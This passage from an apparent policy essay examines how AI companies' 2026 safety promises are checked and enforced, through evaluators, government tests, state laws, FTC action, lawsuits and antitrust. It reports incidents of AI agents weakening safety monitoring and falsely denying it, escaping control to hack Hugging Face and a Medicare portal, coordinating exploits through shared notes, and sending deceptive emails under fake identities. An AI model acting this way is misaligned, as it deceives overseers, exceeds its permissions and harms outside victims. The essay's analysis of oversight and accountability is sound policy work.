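One evaluator can also compare several companies. In early 2026 METR ran a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would escape their developers' control. The companies gave it access to some of their best internal models and to unpublished information. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, it had not left out anything important to its conclusions. When one evaluator reviews several companies, a company that redacts far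 more than its rivals has to explain why.

### Commercial testers

AI companies also use commercial firms, which have a more familiar conflict of interest because they work for the companies that chose them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is working with the consultancy Accenture, as well as with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological threats. The auditors promised in the White House accord will also work for companies that chose them.

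An outside tester can cause an incident as well as detect one. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The testing firm, Irregular, had set up the test incorrectly and given the model internet access, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a secure environment. That may be accurate, but the firm was describing an incident that its own mistake had made possible.

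The companies could reduce this conflict by paying jointly for their testers, as signatories of the Sullivan Principles did with Arthur D. Little. Assigning testers at random, as in the Gujarat trial, would be harder in AI because so few people have the necessary skills.

### Government tests and an unpublished rulebook

Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for money, and they can publish results that embarrass the companies. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails.

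The institute published these numbers even though its own test had let the models reach real targets. It is now building stronger network controls and live monitoring. It also said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so they shouldn't be read as 19 separate failures.

The American arrangement is much less open. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models before release. On 4 August the White House presented it to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish the text, so the public knows about it mainly from people familiar with the talks.

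By those accounts, Nolan reports, it works like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, decides which models the framework covers. The tests behind that decision may be classified.
2. The developer can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the final version.
3. Officials from across the administration review the model in a high-security environment that keeps a detailed record of who uses it.
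4. The company's own employees have limited access to the model during the review.

The fourth step could be valuable because many earlier proposals didn't address what companies do with unreleased models. But the framework apparently leaves out models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese models that most worry US policymakers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that supports stricter rules, objected to the secrecy: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, feared that the government was creating a licensing system behind closed doors. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a rival bill, wanted a civilian agency to run the tests so that people could question it. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer models with the government's approval, and some didn't know whether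 they could submit theirs.

Officials have good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass, and an enemy could learn which dangers the government can't detect. But these reasons don't justify hiding which companies have agreed to what, or what happens when a model does badly. Unless the terms are public, outsiders can't tell whether a company that releases a model without a review has broken its agreement.

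### Employees who speak up

Employees can see things a company hides from everyone else. At least 200 people at Anthropic receive the unredacted risk reports, so they can notice if the public version is misleading. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. They can take complaints about the officer in charge of the policy to a board member. The company also promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

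This protects people who complain, but it doesn't ensure that the public hears about the problem. Anthropic investigates the reports itself and updates its board every quarter. When it confirms a serious safety risk, it must tell the board, but it only "may" tell the public.

Insiders' accounts can help outsiders judge promises they could not otherwise check, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research. But each insider sees only part of a company, and people who leave after a dispute may have a one-sided view. Insiders' accounts are more useful when the company has to publish records that can confirm or contradict them.

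### Researchers with public models

Independent researchers are the freest to check companies' claims, but they usually have the least information. They can try to get a released model to give dangerous answers and publish what they find without asking the developer. They can't examine a model that only the company's staff use, or see how often the company's monitors miss something.

Researchers may also misread a good result. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that it is hard to tell whether a model does well on alignment tests because it is well aligned or because its training taught it to beat the tests. Researchers would need to know more about the training to find out.

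### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

Outsiders still depend heavily on AI companies to report their own failures, as OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 show. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. Most had happened in May or June, so the public may have waited up to five months to learn of some.

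In June, an agent broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay like this could mean that a company kept quiet or didn't notice what its agent had done. Either way, the victim loses time it could have used to secure its systems.

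The July attack on Hugging Face also had a long history before the public knew of it. At a security conference in August, OpenAI researchers traced it to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided the work.

OpenAI does volunteer information that makes it look bad. On 20 October it described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News.

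But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the 19 cases are nearly all the incidents or a small share. The count can't include incidents that OpenAI's internal monitoring missed, and two days after that disclosure, METR said it had found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026).

Counting disclosures is also a poor way to compare companies. A company that looks harder for misbehaviour and reports it honestly will seem more dangerous than one that does neither. A fairer comparison would need common rules on which incidents companies must report and how quickly.

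### How much secrecy is reasonable?

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help people misuse AI and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information privately and publish their evidence and conclusions.

The first reason is strong when a document explains how to get round a filter or what information a model can give about making a virus. It is much weaker when the document gives the date of an incident or says how confident the company is in its own estimate. Learning that Anthropic thought a doubling was plausible would have helped few attackers.

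Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because most claims by AI companies are too vague to verify. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists who have less to gain from fast progress could help write the industry's standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. She offers METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack as an example, though METR did not publish its prompts or code.

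Information that would help competitors is a harder case. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster development is dangerous, there is a safety reason as well as a commercial one for withholding that information. But the redactions also hide evidence of how fast Anthropic is moving, and its remaining promises to delay depend partly on how far ahead of its rivals it is.

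## What can force an AI company to keep its promise?

An AI company that breaks a safety promise now risks lawsuits and investigations, but seldom a penalty larger than the cost of keeping the promise. Since January 2026 California has been able to fine large developers that don't follow their own safety frameworks, but the fines are small and companies can rewrite the frameworks. Older laws against misleading the public may be a bigger threat. Customers, investors and staff have had less leverage over AI companies than universities had over companies in South Africa, or clothing brands had over their suppliers.

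### Laws that turn a framework into a duty

California's law, usually called SB 53, applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

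The framework must cover ten topics, including security, outside assessments and the company's own use of its models. But each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Skipping a safeguard in the current framework breaks the law, but a company can apparently avoid this by first deleting the safeguard and explaining why.

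SB 53 is stricter about timing, because it requires a company to publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the day it makes a new model available to outsiders. The rule has no exception for releases labeled "experimental", so it would probably have settled the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor, Kathy Hochul, signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended law closely tracks California's but differs on penalties and oversight, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write and enforce rules. The regulator could therefore make the requirements more precise without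 a new law. Illinois has also passed a law on the most powerful models.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to do so. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but they still have to comply with the Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
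|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What the company publishes | Its framework, and a risk summary with each new model | Its framework and other disclosures | A summary where needed; the regulator gets the full framework |
| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May it rewrite the framework? | Yes, with a published reason | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but the new version must still meet the code |
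| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

(Law firms' accounts of New York's fines differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, but Hochul's office had announced up to $3 million for repeat violations.)

OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 20 minutes. At that rate, a fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be around $800 million, about 800 times as large as a $1 million fine. A $1 million fine can't outweigh the cost of delaying an important model, though a public finding that a company had broken the law might do more damage than the fine itself.

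### How California's law has worked so far

The first accusation to test SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

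OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test for whether a model could do this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model was already the best in the world at long independent tasks. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

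The dispute shows why it helps to have a court that can interpret a promise. OpenAI's reading would have been final under a voluntary framework, whereas a judge could reject it under SB 53. That can happen only if the attorney general sues, because nobody else can enforce the penalties.

A larger gap appeared in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the incident types it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. An official from California's emergency services office told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, a legal research group, thought it was far from clear whether the California, New York or Illinois laws required a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, said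 it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Later amendments, listed in the California Legislature's analysis, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and kept assessments of models for internal use out of public view.

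By early December, California had not announced a fine under SB 53. But its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

### Federal attempts to override the states

State laws also work only if the federal government doesn't block them. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The Federal Communications Commission had already suggested that it might override such laws. Bonta and other attorneys general objected, according to *Attorney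 General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 was still in force in November 2026. But federal law overrides SB 53, and so does any federal contract that strictly conflicts with it. In principle, a federal agency could therefore sign a contract that releases an AI company from part of the company's own framework.

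OpenAI proposed in June that Congress copy the main state requirements into federal law and then override the states. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that Congress could override the states before the federal requirements are working. Congress can override the states with one sentence, but developing tests and training assessors could take years. In the meantime, companies might have no working law to follow.

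### Broken promises as deception

American consumer law can apply to a company's promise even if no AI law covers it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. If a company falsely tells customers that it monitors its models constantly, the claim may be illegal even if no law requires the monitoring.

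The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It seeks an order instead, and can seek a fine if the company breaks that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant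 costs and change how it designs its models.

A subpoena isn't a finding of deception, but the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is well placed to notice if a company breaks a promise it made in the September accord, because he also helps lead the task force that follows up on it. The companies also have reason to worry about how he might use that position. The administration he serves has already punished Anthropic for refusing its demands, and an investigation can be expensive even for a company that has kept its word.

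States have gone further than the FTC. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, and the complaint describes its response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has tested these allegations yet.

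If Bonta wins, the penalties could be much larger than under SB 53. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each person a company misled as a separate violation. If a judge counted 100,000 people, for example, the maximum would be $250 million.

Bonta may also be able to enforce a binding agreement with OpenAI. The company signed it when his office cleared its restructuring in 2025, and it included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. One was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. Like the brands that accepted arbitration in Bangladesh, OpenAI had made a promise to someone who could take it to court.

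Vague promises are harder to enforce. Florida has sued OpenAI under the state's own deceptive practices law, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* quotes some of the disputed assurances. One describes safety as "core to our mission", which is almost impossible to disprove. But a court can compare an advertisement's promise to parents of "always-on teen safety protections" with what the product did.

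Consumer law also does nothing about a company that never promised to be careful, and little about one that openly withdraws a promise. If Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to halt, it would not be deceiving customers who signed up afterwards.

### Customers, investors and insurers

Business customers could write safety terms into their contracts, as clothing brands did with factories, but few buy enough from an AI company to insist on them.

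Investors have a new legal way to hold the leading AI developers to their promises because these companies are moving to sell shares to the public. A company that does so must tell buyers about serious risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. OpenAI filed for a share offering in June 2026. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that 42 states jointly subpoenaed the company within days. *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* (The Next Web) notes that OpenAI would have to disclose Florida's lawsuit to investors too.

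This gives executives a reason to avoid false statements about safety, but not necessarily to act more safely. If an AI company holds back its best model at an investor's request, the investor gives up part of what they paid for.

Insurers could refuse to cover companies that lack certain safeguards, much as they require sprinklers in a warehouse. So far they have shown more interest in excluding AI from coverage. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) reports that Verisk, which drafts standard insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2025 and is considering others for AI agents. Insurers have no reason to check a company's safeguards against a risk they don't cover. But businesses that can't get insurance may demand that AI developers pay for any damage their models cause, which would give developers a stronger reason to prevent it.

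### What staff can do

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The more than 1,100 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

AI companies need these people more than clothing factories need any one worker, and rivals would gladly hire many of them. In 2018, Google's staff used that bargaining power to push the company out of a single contract, which it could leave on its own. The signatories in 2026 wanted to slow the race between companies, which no employer could do alone. One of them, who works at Google DeepMind, still wanted government action after OpenAI's pause in August, arguing that a company that is behind has too much to lose by pausing. The employee doubted that xAI, for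 example, would ever choose to pause, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. A summer of hacking incidents made that easier, and the letter may have too, so it is hard to say how much influence the staff had.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

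Several AI leaders now want a single body to oversee all the companies. On 14 July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American-led one modelled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokers fund and the government's Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. The new body would test advanced models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part could be voluntary at first, but passing might later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. According to Faegre Drinker, Bloomberg reported three days later that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar proposal.

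*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes how Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint standards body by September. OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require leading developers to let in outside evaluators. Musk suggested that rivals, including Chinese companies, test one another's models.

FINRA has power because American brokers that deal with the public generally have to join, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. An industry association also ran Responsible Care, but a chemical company could leave and keep selling chemicals. An AI standards body would have the same weakness as long as membership was voluntary. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wanted companies to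 be required to fix the problems testers find.

The proposals differ most on what happens when a model fails. Under the plan OpenAI published in June, a government institute would have to evaluate each leading model before release, but couldn't block the release. Khan notes that a company could release its model if the institute missed its deadline. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government stop or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

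### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November, Amodei outlined legislation for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. The government could block risky training, and the law would impose a longer version of the waiting period that Anthropic is trying out. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

Axios reported that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control, often by keeping out competitors. The suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic already does much of what the plan would require, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer. Khan similarly argues that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's proposal could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to join the leading group.

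But the charge doesn't fit some parts of Amodei's plan well. A waiting period most hurts the company that has just built the strongest model, which has often been Anthropic. An administration that has tried to cut Anthropic out of federal work could also gain the power to block training. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of capture by exempting smaller developers, as SB 53 partly does, and by having taxpayers or the largest companies pay for the tests. If they rejected every rule that a leading company supported, they would have few left, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all asked for some kind of mandatory testing.

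### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. An agreement to hold back new products would normally be suspect because it leaves customers with fewer choices. This is a problem for AI safety because companies say they can't pause unless their rivals do too.

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

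The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement. Four executives can hold the same opinion without making a deal, and a company that delays a model on its own doesn't break antitrust law. OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's in November are therefore fairly safe from antitrust claims. The legal risk grows if companies promise one another to stop, which is the promise most likely to solve the prisoner's dilemma.

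The lawsuit may discourage useful cooperation even if it fails, because company lawyers tend to be cautious about meetings with rivals. Most antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their opposition is understandable, since companies could use a broad exemption to fix prices or keep out competitors in the name of safety. Regulators could use guidance to explain which discussions are acceptable, though it wouldn't stop customers from suing.

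Legislation avoids most of the antitrust problem. Companies may lobby together for a law, even one that limits competition, and a company that waits 60 days because the law requires it has not conspired with its competitors.

### Do enforceable promises become weaker promises?

A company that can be sued for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Anthropic's timing fits this objection. SB 53 began binding large developers to their frameworks on 1 January 2026, and on 24 February Anthropic withdrew its promise to halt. GovAI notes that the company had published a separate framework to meet its legal duties. Anthropic could therefore put what the law required in one document and its broader ambitions in another.

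However, Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, and companies were weakening their promises well before any law made them binding. In 2025, before SB 53 passed, Google dropped its pledge on weapons, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival lacked them, and Anthropic relaxed its security standard. Competition seems to have been enough to cause these changes.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is better evidence for the objection. Once its framework had legal force, OpenAI had a strong reason to defend the narrowest reading of an unclear sentence in it. A company may avoid similar disputes by making fewer commitments it could break in the next version of its framework.

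OpenAI's later conduct suggests the opposite. In August it slowed Astra, as its framework required, when ignoring the framework could have been illegal. It then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, although it had fought an earlier bill and hadn't supported SB 53 until the governor signed it. OpenAI gave up little by asking, and the change would have bound its rivals too, but a company that simply wanted fewer duties wouldn't have made the request.

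The objection is strongest against a law that enforces whatever a company writes. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The EU's code is less vulnerable because it specifies what a framework must contain, so a signatory can't escape a duty by deleting it from its framework.

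It is hard to set a minimum when nobody knows how to measure the danger. Khan notes that there are no agreed tests for losing control of a model or for AI that improves itself. Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend California's approach partly for this reason in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They argue that companies have much of the expertise, and that making them disclose more gives lawmakers evidence for stricter rules later. According to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026), California lawmakers proposed in December to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. They had dropped a milder audit requirement from SB 53 the year before.
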